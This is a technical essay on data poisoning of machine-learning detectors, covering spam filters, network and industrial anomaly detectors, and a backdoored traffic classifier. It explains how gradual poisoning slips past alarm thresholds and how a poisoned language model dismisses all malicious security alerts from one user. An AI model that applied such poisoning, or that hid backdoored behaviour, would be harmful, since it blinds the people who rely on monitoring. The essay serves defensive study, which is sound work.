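Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 1 spam message and 19 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.05, strong evidence of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 junk messages that all contain the word, and the user correctly labels them as spam. Before the adjustment for rare words, the score rises to 0.84. A more common word, found in 10 spam and 190 legitimate messages, also starts at 0.05 but rises only to 0.36. The attack requires no mislabeled messages, and the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter, because a message can contain a whole dictionary.

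Nelson and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a spam filter, using a public collection built around the email of the energy company Enron. The filter's training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, built from a list of the 90,000 most common words in online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack messages built from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings.

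The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training mail, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together. A limit on message length might have stopped this version of the attack, though Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

Users have good reason to switch off a poisoned spam filter. People rarely look in the spam folder, so legitimate messages that land there are often lost. A user who knows this has to search the folder regularly, and then the filter saves no time. If half of 100 incoming messages are spam, the poisoned filter sends 18 legitimate messages to the spam folder, while a user without a filter has to look at 50 junk messages. Switching the filter off is better if losing or hunting for one legitimate message is worse than deleting three junk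 ones, as it surely is for most people. Nelson and colleagues tested the filter but not its users, so it is a prediction, though a believable one, that users would switch it off.

Turning off a filter that visibly fails is a sensible decision for the user, but it is also what the spammer wants, because all the advertising then arrives. The spammer poisoned the filter to cause that failure.

One of the defences tested also shows that a poisoned filter's fitness for its task depends on what the user requires. This defence let the filter choose new cut-off scores from the poisoned mail itself. Legitimate messages then never landed in the spam category, which would satisfy a user who cared only about lost mail. But nearly all the spam was classified as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, so a user who wanted spam kept out of sight would have gained very little.

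### What happens after the verdict

Withdrawing a poisoned model ends its errors but also any useful work it still did. In the million-event example, 100 attacks a day reach a detector that misses 5 when clean and 60 after poisoning. Even if the detector was rightly judged unfit, switching it off without a replacement makes things worse, because all 100 attacks then go unnoticed.

The effect of withdrawing a model depends on how the system treats unchecked events. A system that fails open lets them all through, so a mailbox without its filter accepts every message. A system that fails closed blocks them all, so a door stays locked when its lock can't recognise anyone. A detector that only raises alarms can't fail closed, because it doesn't block anything.

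The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *c* again be the cost of a successful attack, *q* the chance that other safeguards fail too, and *b* the base rate. Let *k* be the cost of blocking one harmless event. Over *N* events:

- cost of letting everything pass = *N* × *b* × *q* × *c*
- cost of blocking everything = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *k*

Blocking does less harm than letting everything pass when *c*/*k* is greater than (1 − *b*)/(*b* × *q*). With one attack in 10,000 events and no other safeguard, a successful attack has to do about 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless event. If another safeguard stops nine attacks in ten, the ratio has to be about 100,000. For email, where half the traffic may be spam but each piece does little harm, letting everything pass is clearly right. For the door to a chemical store, blocking may be right even if impostors are very rare.

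The formula treats *k* as constant, which is too simple. Staff can put up with a locked door for ten minutes, but after a day they will prop it open. In an industrial plant, a blocked command may be the one that closes a valve. An attacker who knows how the system fails can also choose the poisoning accordingly. Forcing the system's withdrawal clears the way for an intrusion if it fails open, or shuts down the service if it fails closed.

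Rollback, the return to an earlier version of the model, is usually the quickest repair. It works only if the owner kept that version and knows that it predates the poisoning. If the model is retrained weekly and the attack was sudden, last week's version may be good enough. If the attacker added a few records at a time over several months, every recent version is suspect, and the last safe one may be too old to recognise current attacks.

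Retraining takes longer and needs clean records. If the poison is still in the archive, the new model will learn the same mistakes. Nelson and colleagues proposed a check that trains a small filter with and without each candidate message and counts the errors on 50 other messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught every dictionary message and no ordinary spam, but the trial used only 120 ordinary messages, and they call it preliminary. In *interesting paper*, a post on the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) remarked that he probably did something similar by intuition when he trained a filter by hand.

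Removing the training messages that visibly hurt a model doesn't guarantee that the remaining data are clean. This check failed against messages aimed at one particular future email, because their damage doesn't show until that email arrives.

People can take over from a model if the volume is small. A clerk can check the identity of 200 visitors a day, but reviewing a million network events a day at five minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours of work daily. In practice, manual monitoring of a busy network covers only a small sample of events, which leaves the organisation with almost no protection.

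Article 15 allows for "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but it doesn't prescribe any particular fallback.

### Is visible failure the mild outcome?

Security researchers often worry less about a model that fails openly than about one that fails in secret. This is a good argument when somebody notices the open failure and stops the harm, but it depends on how soon they notice and what they can do next.

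Suppose the owner of the million-event detector checks once a week whether its miss rate meets a requirement, because poisoning would barely change its accuracy. If poisoning is equally likely on any day, the test reveals it after three and a half days on average. Retraining then takes two weeks. Suppose also that the older version misses 10 attacks a day because it wasn't trained on the latest attacks. The table counts the missed attacks beyond the five a day that the clean detector would have missed.

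| What runs during retraining | Missed per day meanwhile | Extra missed attacks in all |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | about 1,520 |
| The poisoned detector | 60 | about 960 |
| An older version | 10 | about 260 |

A hidden failure that raises daily misses from 5 to 10 adds about 1,830 misses over a year. With a good fallback, the open failure adds far fewer, although it added eleven times as many per day before the test. With no fallback, it adds nearly as many as the hidden failure, and an attacker who caused it can save the serious attempts for the two weeks when nobody is watching. Without the weekly test, the poisoned detector would exceed the hidden failure's yearly total in little more than a month.

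So the claim holds for owners who have regular measurements, a fallback, and clean data for testing and retraining. Many small organisations that buy a detector and let it update itself probably have none of these.

Poisoning can damage a model without making it unfit for its task by the definition used here. Suppose accuracy falls from 97% to 93% against a requirement of 90%. The model still passes, although its error rate has more than doubled, from 3% to 7%, and on a test of 1,000 records a four-point fall is far too large to blame on chance. If the owner chose 90% because the task tolerates ten errors in a hundred, the model is rightly judged fit. But if the owner chose it because the first model cleared it easily, a poisoner can lower accuracy by up to seven points without the model being judged unfit, whether or not the task tolerates the extra errors.

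In either case someone should find out why accuracy fell. A second rule can require this, for instance by triggering an investigation whenever accuracy drops more than two points below that of the approved version. The comparison has to be with a fixed version, because an attacker who lowers accuracy by half a point at each of eight updates would pass every comparison with the previous version. Ordinary drift will sometimes trigger an investigation, which takes an engineer's time but doesn't interrupt the service. Under Article 15, a provider who had declared 97% would also have trouble calling 93% consistent performance, even though it met its internal requirement. None of these checks shows whether the four lost points all belong to one kind of attack.

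A poisoned test set is worse, because it makes the verdict unreliable. In a test of 1,000 events, for example, the poisoned source might have labelled 70 attacks as harmless. The clean detector recognises those 70 attacks and makes 30 mistakes on other events. The poisoned detector has learned to accept the 70 attacks as harmless, and it makes the same 30 mistakes.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy on the poisoned test |
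|---|---|---|
| Clean detector | 97% | 90% |
| Poisoned detector | 90% | 97% |

An owner who releases whichever version scores higher will replace the good detector with the bad one and record an improvement. If the requirement is 95%, the good detector fails and the bad one passes. Similarly, the decision tree that Nwokoye and colleagues trained on fully flipped labels scored 5.8% on correct labels but would have scored 94.2% on labels flipped in the same way.

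Random errors in the test labels make an accurate model look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, a detector with a true accuracy of 97% scores about 87.6%, and its owner may withdraw a sound model. An attacker who can alter only the test data could use this to get a working system taken out of service.

The usual advice is to keep a separate test set that people have checked by hand and that the training pipeline can't write to. About 290 records are enough to put a score of 93% two standard errors above a 90% threshold, but checking a requirement on the miss rate takes a similar number of attacks, which are much harder to collect. The set also goes out of date as the data drifts, so after a year or two the owner has to add new records, which will probably come from the same source that feeds the model.

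## When an anomaly detector learns to accept attacks as normal

When an anomaly detector's training data includes attacks labeled as normal, the detector gives similar attacks lower anomaly scores. It stops raising alerts for them once those scores drop below the threshold. The number of mislabeled records needed depends on how the detector measures distance from normal.

### Three ways to hide the same attack

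Suppose a detector measures the size of requests to a website. It has learned from 100 ordinary requests averaging 50 kilobytes, and it flags any request that differs from that average by more than 10 kilobytes, a distance called its radius. It therefore accepts requests of 40 to 60 kilobytes and flags a 65-kilobyte attack.

Someone now adds ten of these attacks to the training records, by mistake or on purpose. The average rises to 51.4, so the detector accepts requests of up to 61.4 kilobytes but still flags the attack. Getting the detector to accept the attack would take 50 such records, which would raise the average to 55.

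Many other detectors set the radius from the spread of the training data, for example at three standard deviations, and these fail much sooner. If the radius is 10 kilobytes on clean records, the ten attacks raise it to 16.1, because a few distant records greatly increase the spread. The detector then accepts everything from 35.3 to 67.4 kilobytes, including the attack.

A detector can also compare each request with its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. An attacker then needs to add only five records of 65 kilobytes to that data to hide the attack, because the attack's fifth-nearest neighbour will be an identical record. This works whether the detector was trained on 100 clean requests or a million.

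Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. When the average moves up to 55, the detector starts to flag ordinary requests between 40 and 45 kilobytes, and somebody may ask why. When the accepted range widens, false alarms become rarer. When five records create a separate pocket of accepted values around 65, the detector treats all other values as before, just as a backdoored classifier behaves normally until its trigger appears in the input.

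### Poisoning a traffic detector

In *Antidote*, an early study of this weakness in network monitoring, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested ways to poison a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry traffic over long distances. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector treats those patterns as normal and scores each new measurement by how much of it they don't explain. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, usually produces a high score.

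PCA chooses the directions in which the data have the most variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so distant records count far more than near ones. Suppose 100 clean measurements have a variance of 9 along one main pattern and 1 across it. The detector keeps only the main pattern and raises an alarm when a measurement lies more than 4 units from it. An attack 6 units away sets off the alarm.

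Ten copies of that attack in the training data raise the variance across the pattern to about 3.9. The variance along the pattern is still about 8.2, so PCA keeps the same pattern and the detector still catches the attack. But if the attacker adds ten measurements that lie 12 units away from the pattern, the variance across it reaches 12.8. PCA then uses the direction across the old pattern as the main direction, and the attack leaves no remainder. The detector also starts to flag ordinary swings along the old pattern. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, it would flag about 18% of them.

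As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme records. The new detector resisted poisoning and raised significantly fewer false alarms than the poisoned PCA detector.

### How far an attacker can push a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far poisoning can move a detector that keeps learning. Like the request-size detector, their detector uses an average and a fixed radius, but each event can have many features. It updates the average after each event it accepts. The attacker can send events but can't alter stored ones.

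The attacker moves the average furthest in a single step by sending an event at the edge of the accepted range, on the side where the intended attack lies. The detector accepts the event, and the average moves slightly toward it. The edge moves with the average, so the next event can go a little further. Kloft and Laskov measure progress as the displacement *D*, the distance the average has moved divided by the radius. The attacker has to move the average from 50 to 55 to hide the 65-kilobyte attack, so *D* is 0.5.

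The number of events an attacker needs depends heavily on how much past data the detector remembers. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, each new event counts for less than the one before, and an attacker facing *n* initial records needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) events to achieve a displacement of *D*. With 100 initial records, that is 65 events for a displacement of 0.5 and 1,909 for a displacement of 3. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph, and point out that such a detector can hardly adjust when normal behaviour changes.

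If the detector keeps only *n* records and drops an old one for each new one, every attack event moves the average by 1/*n* of the radius. With *n* = 100, the attacker needs 50 events to move it by 0.5 radii and 300 to move it by 3. Kloft and Laskov compared several rules for choosing which record to drop, and none prevented this steady progress. With many features, dropping the record most similar to the new one let the attacker advance even faster than dropping an average one, even though it preserves variety.

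All these figures assume that the attacker sends every event. Normally the detector also receives ordinary events, which pull the average back. Suppose the request-size detector recalculates its average each week from that week's requests, and the attacker places a fixed share of them at the upper edge.

| Average after | Attacker sends 20% | Attacker sends 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
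| Week 1 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Week 2 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
| Week 3 | 52.48 | 58.75 |
| Many weeks | 52.5 | 60 |

An attacker who sends half the requests hides the 65-kilobyte attack in the first week. If the attacker sends only a fifth of them, the detector never accepts more than 62.5 kilobytes, however long the attacker continues. Ordinary requests pull the average back harder the further it moves, until their pull balances the attacker's push.

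This is the main bound in Kloft and Laskov's analysis. If the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the training data, then:

- greatest expected displacement = *ν* ÷ (1 − *ν*)
- share needed for a displacement *D* = *D* ÷ (1 + *D*)

For a displacement of 0.5, the attacker needs more than a third of the traffic.

The bound assumes that the detector starts from clean data, that its radius never changes, and that the attacker knows the current model exactly. Assuming such a well-informed attacker makes the bound cautious. The bound also assumes that the average of ordinary events stays the same, which is harder to accept because people retrain detectors when normal behaviour drifts. If ordinary requests grow from 50 to 53 kilobytes over a year, the detector follows them, and the attacker has less distance to cover.

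Another assumption is that the detector accepts every ordinary event. In the weekly example, once the average reaches 52.5 kilobytes, the detector rejects ordinary requests between 40 and 42.5 kilobytes. Those requests no longer pull the average down, so the attack can accelerate. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops learning and restores a safe version when the false-positive rate exceeds a limit. With this rule, and if ordinary events are spread symmetrically, the greatest expected displacement stays close to the original bound. For an attacker with 20% of the traffic and a false-positive limit of 0.5%, it rises only from 0.25 to about 0.256.

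They tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute, together with 20 real exploits. An attacker who sent all the new data had to replace 2% to 35% of the training records to hide an exploit. When ordinary traffic continued, the bound predicted that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulations agreed well with these predictions. The exploit with a predicted share of 15.2% succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%, and the one with a predicted share of 5.5% succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

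These shares are small because the exploits lay only 6% to 18% of the radius outside the accepted range. An attacker can reach them more easily on a smaller site. To make up 5.5% of the traffic, the attacker must send about 58,000 requests a day to a site that gets a million ordinary ones, but only 58 to a site that gets a thousand.

### A captured level sensor

Ordinary data can't pull the average back if the attacker controls the only source. An attacker who has taken over a tank's level sensor can falsify every reading from it, so *ν* is 100% for that variable. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) studied this case in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*.

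The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then rebuilds them. It learns to rebuild normal readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. It raises an alarm only if every error in a short run exceeds a threshold, so it ignores brief spikes. The plant periodically retrains the detector on new readings that raised no alarm.

The attacker wants to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it. A sudden false reading that large would set off the alarm, so the attacker first sends smaller ones, each close enough to normal to pass, and waits for the detector to learn them as normal. The poisoned readings must also not make the detector flag genuine readings, because a burst of false alarms could expose the attack.

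Kravchik and colleagues tried this on seven attacks modelled on those in the SWaT water-treatment data, each of which falsified the reading of one level sensor. Three would be expected to overflow a tank, and the other four to drain one and damage a pump. They chose the poison in two ways and tested both methods against four versions of the detector, which examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings.

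The simpler method moved in the largest steps that raised no alarm. It hid six of the seven attacks from every version of the detector. It hid the seventh, which lowers the reported level by a millimetre a second, only from the version that examined two readings at a time. It succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector version, and each success needed between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. The more elaborate method succeeded in 20 combinations.

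The attacker's main obstacle was the need to avoid alarms. Halving the detector's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 forced the attacker to use more poison and made many attempts fail. On this data, the detector could have used a threshold as low as 0.05 without false alarms. Longer sequences also made most attacks harder to hide, but lowered the detector's F1-score only from 0.846 to about 0.83.

Running two detectors side by side helped even more in a small test on artificial signals. The attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to hide a large attack from a detector that examined two readings, 5 to hide it from one that examined 22, and 62 to hide it from both together.

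The amount of poison matters because more poison takes longer to deliver. On the artificial signals, large attacks often required several times as much poison as the original training data. In a real plant, conditions may change in the meantime, or an operator may notice the odd readings. The attacker in these tests also knew the detector's internal parameters and retraining schedule. Even so, Kravchik and colleagues consider their methods too slow to calculate poison in real time.

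The researchers worked with recorded data, so the plant could not react. In a running plant, the controller would also receive each false reading and, already during the poisoning, start to fill or drain the tank slightly wrongly. An attacker who alters only the stored records avoids this.

### Eleven detectors on the same plant's data

Ozbek and colleagues studied altered records in the SWaT experiment introduced earlier. They corrupted the training data of 11 anomaly detectors with poisoning budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack readings to the normal data. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, without aiming to hide any particular attack. Feature noise adds no attack readings but slightly alters some normal ones.

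The table gives each detector's results on clean data and its largest loss under any kind and amount of corruption.

| Detector | What it looks for | Clean F1 | Attacks missed when clean | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Sequences of 30 readings that an autoencoder rebuilds badly | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local Outlier Factor (LOF) | Readings in sparser surroundings than their neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
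| ABOD | Unusual angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Single readings that the network rebuilds badly | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| KNN | A large distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Readings outside a curved boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Readings that the main patterns explain badly | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
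| HBOS | Rare values, one variable at a time | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Readings far from large clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation Forest | Readings that a few random splits separate from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | Readings far from a centre calculated without outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage, much of it at a budget of 1%. At that budget, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for LSTM-AE. LOF, KNN and ABOD each missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one setting.

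Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at low budgets, but as the budget grew, it severely harmed the same three detectors. Feature noise had little effect, which is unsurprising because its typical size was only 15% of each variable's standard deviation.

LOF, KNN and ABOD score a reading by comparing it with its neighbours, so a few attack readings can make nearby values count as normal, as in the request-size example. PCA, HBOS, Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM rely on broader summaries of the data.

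The experiment may exaggerate this difference. SWaT contains one reading per second, and for every detector except LSTM-AE, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings randomly between training and test sets. An injected attack reading may therefore have been recorded one second before a test reading and be almost identical to it. The results show that a mislabelled attack can make a detector miss a repeat of the same attack, but they are weaker evidence that it would make the detector miss a different attack later.

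LSTM-AE has a related problem because some of the injected readings may also appear in its test. The test covers the second half of the attack period, and the injected readings were selected at random from the whole period.

Isolation Forest was the most stable detector, but it missed about 42% of attack readings even when its training data were clean. PCA's F1-score in its worst condition, about 0.768, was still higher than Isolation Forest's on clean data, so a small drop in score is not enough reason to choose a detector.

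LOF may still be the better choice if the archive is very likely to be clean. If the only danger is 1% random injection, LOF has the higher expected F1-score as long as the chance of contamination is below about one in seven. This comparison relies on F1, which is only a rough measure of a detector's value.

PCA's small loss doesn't contradict Rubinstein and colleagues, who had chosen it as their example of a detector that attackers can poison, because Ozbek and colleagues didn't design their poison to exploit PCA. In the earlier example, ten copies of an attack left PCA's main direction unchanged, while ten records placed twice as far away replaced it. The 2026 results suggest that PCA can tolerate some attacks mislabeled as normal by accident, but they don't show that it would withstand an attacker who knows how it works. The ranking also partly reflects the settings, because apart from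 the neural networks, Ozbek and colleagues tuned only PCA and the one-class SVM for this data.

The experiment's most generous assumption is that the defender has clean, correctly labelled attacks for resetting the threshold after poisoning. If poisoning lowered all the attack scores somewhat, the defender could lower the threshold too and recover some of the lost detections.

Many operators have no such collection of attacks. They might instead set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the supposedly normal archive would raise an alarm. If that archive contains one attack reading for every 100 clean ones, at most about one in ten of the attack readings can lie above the threshold, even if the model ranks every attack above every normal reading. Isolation Forest or PCA could therefore fail badly in such a plant despite their stability in the experiment.

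### From a missed alarm to an overflowing tank

One of the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues hid makes the water level in the first tank appear dangerously low, so the controller lets more water in. As an invented example, if the tank has a floor area of 1.5 square metres and 2.7 cubic metres of water flow in each hour with none flowing out, the level rises by 30 millimetres a minute. If the water starts 300 millimetres below the rim, the tank overflows after ten minutes.

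A working detector would detect the attack early enough in those ten minutes for somebody to close the valve. After poisoning, the detector raises no alarm, and the tank overflows unless something else stops the inflow.

An interlock, which automatically forces equipment into a safe state when a set condition occurs, might prevent an overflow. One example is a float switch near the tank's rim that closes the inlet valve. The interlock works here only if it has its own sensor and can close the valve independently of the controller. If it read the falsified level sensor, it would leave the valve open.

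The attacks that drain a tank send the controller a falsely high level reading, so it stops the inflow while the pump keeps running. A switch that stops the pump when its suction pressure falls could save the pump, because the switch measures the pump's actual condition.

Some plants also have a fixed alarm for dangerously low water, which poisoning can't change. In this example the alarm would go off, because the false reading is below its limit. But it would indicate that the tank is nearly empty, and the operator's natural response would be to add water. An operator who first compared the level with the inflow meter, looked at a camera or walked to the tank would discover that the reading is false.

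Kravchik and colleagues argue that spare sensors, such as a backup level sensor, guard against faults rather than deliberate attacks, because an attacker who can reach one sensor can often reach the other. The two usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier.

In the expected-harm formula, these safeguards determine *q*, the chance that a missed attack succeeds. The cost *c* depends on what the tank holds. Clean water may run harmlessly into a drain, while a treatment chemical could injure someone. Neither Kravchik and colleagues nor Ozbek and colleagues tested interlocks or operators, so their miss rates don't measure how often a tank would overflow.

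### Checking the data before retraining

Many systems retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps out obvious attacks but does little against gradual poisoning, because the attacker designs every poisoned reading to pass the current detector. After each update, the detector accepts readings slightly further from normal than before.

A better filter must be partly independent of the current model. Kloft and Laskov describe a scheme by other researchers that trains many small models on separate parts of the data and discards records that some of them classify as abnormal. The scheme removed small amounts of accidental contamination, but an attacker who knows the small models can still design records that all of them accept.

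Owners can also run the retrained detector on an old set of ordinary events and count the false alarms. This requires no labelled attacks and directly tests the condition in Kloft and Laskov's stopping rule. They suggest holding new data for perhaps 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate. The delay also gives staff time to discover an intrusion and remove its records from the held data.

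But counting false alarms helps the owner detect only a shift in the accepted range. If the range has widened or gained a pocket, false alarms stay the same or fall. The owner can detect widening by comparing the detector's radius with that of an approved version. To find pockets, the owner has to replay known or simulated attacks after each update and record their scores.

The scores give earlier warning than the alarms. Suppose the attacker sends 35% of the requests in the weekly example. The 65-kilobyte attack starts 15 kilobytes from the average, and that distance falls to 11.5 after the first week, 10.3 after the second and 9.8 after the third. The alarm threshold is 10 kilobytes, so the attack still triggers the alarm after two weeks, and the detector still passes a pass-or-fail test. The score shows after one week that the attack's margin over the threshold has fallen by 70%, from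 5 kilobytes to 1.5. Tracking scores works only for attacks similar to those in the owner's collection.

If an attacker controls a sensor, access controls on the plant's archive can't help, because the readings are already false when they arrive. The plant can instead compare the reported level with the measured inflow. In the overflow example, the inflow meter records 0.45 cubic metres in ten minutes, so the level should rise by 300 millimetres. If the sensor reports no rise, those readings should not enter the training data. Retraining can't weaken this rule, because it isn't learned from the data. To get past it, the attacker has to falsify the flow meter's readings as well. The check must allow for measurement errors, though, so an attacker may still be able to shift the level readings very slowly without being detected.

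Every check that can stop retraining can also leave the detector out of date. Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the limit on false alarms too low would keep updates switched off almost permanently. The old model would then fall behind as the data drift. An attacker who can't poison the detector might deliberately trigger the check to keep an outdated version in service, so someone has to find out why the check stopped the update and approve a clean replacement.

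## When attacks are missed although overall accuracy looks acceptable

A poisoned model can fail on every input of one kind and work normally on everything else. The errors in such a targeted failure are limited to one user, one kind of attack, or the inputs that carry a backdoor's trigger. Accuracy is an average over all test cases, so it may barely change.

### How much accuracy a blind spot costs

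Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the test set, and poisoning changes the model's answers only within that group. Then:

- loss of accuracy = *s* × (the group's error rate after poisoning − its error rate before)

The difference in brackets can't exceed 1, so accuracy falls by at most *s*, even if the model gets every case in the group wrong. If a user called Alice accounts for 5 of 1,000 test alerts, wrong answers on all five lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. That loss is too small to tell from chance, because the measured accuracy of a model that is truly 95% accurate typically varies by about 0.7 points between random samples of that size. If the test contains none of her alerts, measured accuracy doesn't fall at all. The same usually happens with a backdoor, because the owner doesn't know the trigger and ordinary test data don't contain it.

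Measuring the false-negative rate (FNR) instead helps only a little, because the same limit applies, with *s* now the group's share of the attacks in the test. If two of 100 test attacks involve Alice's account, missing both raises the FNR by at most two points.

High overall accuracy does rule out high error rates on large groups of test cases. A model with accuracy *a* is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the test, so its error rate on a group that makes up a share *s* of the test is at most (1 − *a*)/*s*. At 97% accuracy, the model can be wrong on at most 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of the test, but it can be wrong on all of a group that makes up 3% or less.

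An attacker can make a model fail on a small group of inputs with only a few poisoned examples. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) distinguish target damage, the harm to the chosen group, from collateral damage, the harm to everything else. They added 126 poisoned examples to the training data for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The model then misclassified 74% of the images in one group, while its accuracy on the rest stayed close to that of a clean model. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, because the model misclassifies ordinary members of the group. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) shows that some groups are more vulnerable than others, so a test on one group is weak evidence about another.

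### Alerts from one user

A security team that receives thousands of alerts a day may let a language model dismiss the harmless ones. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that does this at a critical infrastructure operator. The team downloads a tuned version of the model it already uses, which scores higher on a security benchmark. Someone has poisoned that version to dismiss every alert from one user.

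To test the idea, they made up 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a line about a suspicious process and a label. They made another 200 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them all benign, using half for training and half for testing. They then tuned two freely available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with and without the mislabelled alerts.

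| Model | Training | Accuracy on validation data | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned on clean alerts | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | Not tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Tuned on clean alerts | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Tuned on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |

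According to Karlsen and Eilertsen, the poisoned models improve greatly on the untuned ones, but this improvement hides a complete failure for one user. They are right about the failure, but the improvement may not be real. If the validation data kept the original mix of alerts, a program that called every alert benign would score about 85%, higher than either poisoned model.

The poisoned models may have labelled every alert benign. The untuned Qwen3 model scored 17.3% and the poisoned one 82.7%, which add up to 100%. That would happen if the untuned model called every alert malicious, the poisoned model called every alert benign, and 82.7% of the validation alerts were benign. It would also explain why two different models got the same score. This is only an inference, because Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the models dismissed. If it is right,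 the failure wasn't targeted, and the models would have dismissed an attack on any user's account.

The bound also suggests that the poisoning caused errors beyond Alice's alerts. The poisoned Llama model scored 13.3 points below the cleanly tuned one. Errors on her alerts alone could explain that gap only if those alerts made up at least 13.3% of the validation data.

Another reason the Qwen3 result is weak evidence is that, even after clean tuning, the model beat the program that labels every alert benign by only about a point and dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts. Poisoning raised that share by 29 points, compared with 80 points for Llama.

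All the data were synthetic, and every alert had the same simple structure. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge this limitation, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to real logs. But a team working with real logs could make the same mistake of comparing the new model only with the untuned one. A rise from 18% to 83% looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know that clean tuning would have reached 96%.

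A useful model can also have an accuracy near 83%. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, reports 82.6% for a model tested on real detections that people had labelled. It also reports results for benign and malicious detections separately, which would reveal whether a model gave the same answer every time.

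### A trigger in network traffic

Spelter and colleagues planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies network flows. A flow is a summary of one connection, including its duration and the number and timing of its packets. They used the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data set, which describes each flow with more than 80 such features. They focused on four common kinds of attack, including botnet traffic and brute-force attacks, which try one password after another. The trigger was a chosen change to one or two features.

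The backdoored detector remained about 97% accurate on ordinary flows, as the bound would suggest for a test without the trigger.

For brute-force attacks, Spelter and colleagues report how often the trigger worked at different doses, and how often it still worked after they repaired the network by removing the neurons most involved in the backdoor and tuning the rest on clean data.

| Share of training data poisoned | Trigger works | Trigger works after repair |
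|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the figure in the paper's main claim, this trigger fails nearly three times in four. Some triggers that combined two features succeeded much more often, so the claim holds only for some triggers. The difference between 0.001% and 0.005% matters little in practice, because in a training set of ten million flows they amount to 100 and 500 records, and no one is likely to spot either by reading through the data.

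Spelter and colleagues also propose a way to find the trigger. They take flows that the detector classifies as attacks and, for each feature, look for the smallest change to that feature alone that makes the detector classify most of them as harmless. If the detector has a backdoor, this change should be unusually small for the poisoned feature.

This search doesn't work well by itself, because clean detectors are also easy to fool through some features. In one poisoned detector, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st. Spelter and colleagues therefore run the same search on a reference model with the same structure, trained on a small set of trusted data, and rank the features by how much the two models differ. This moved the poisoned feature to first place.

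The paper claims that the poisoned feature always stands out, but in one of its examples that feature ranks second, with a score of 0.889 against 0.914 for a clean feature. The search also changes only one feature at a time, so it may miss a trigger that needs two features together.

A more basic problem is that some feature will score at least 0.67 whenever the two models differ at all, even if both are clean, because the method divides each difference by the largest one it finds. The ranking can help an owner locate a trigger in a detector already known to be poisoned, but a high rank doesn't show that the detector is poisoned. All the results come from one data set and one type of network.

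### Models used for control

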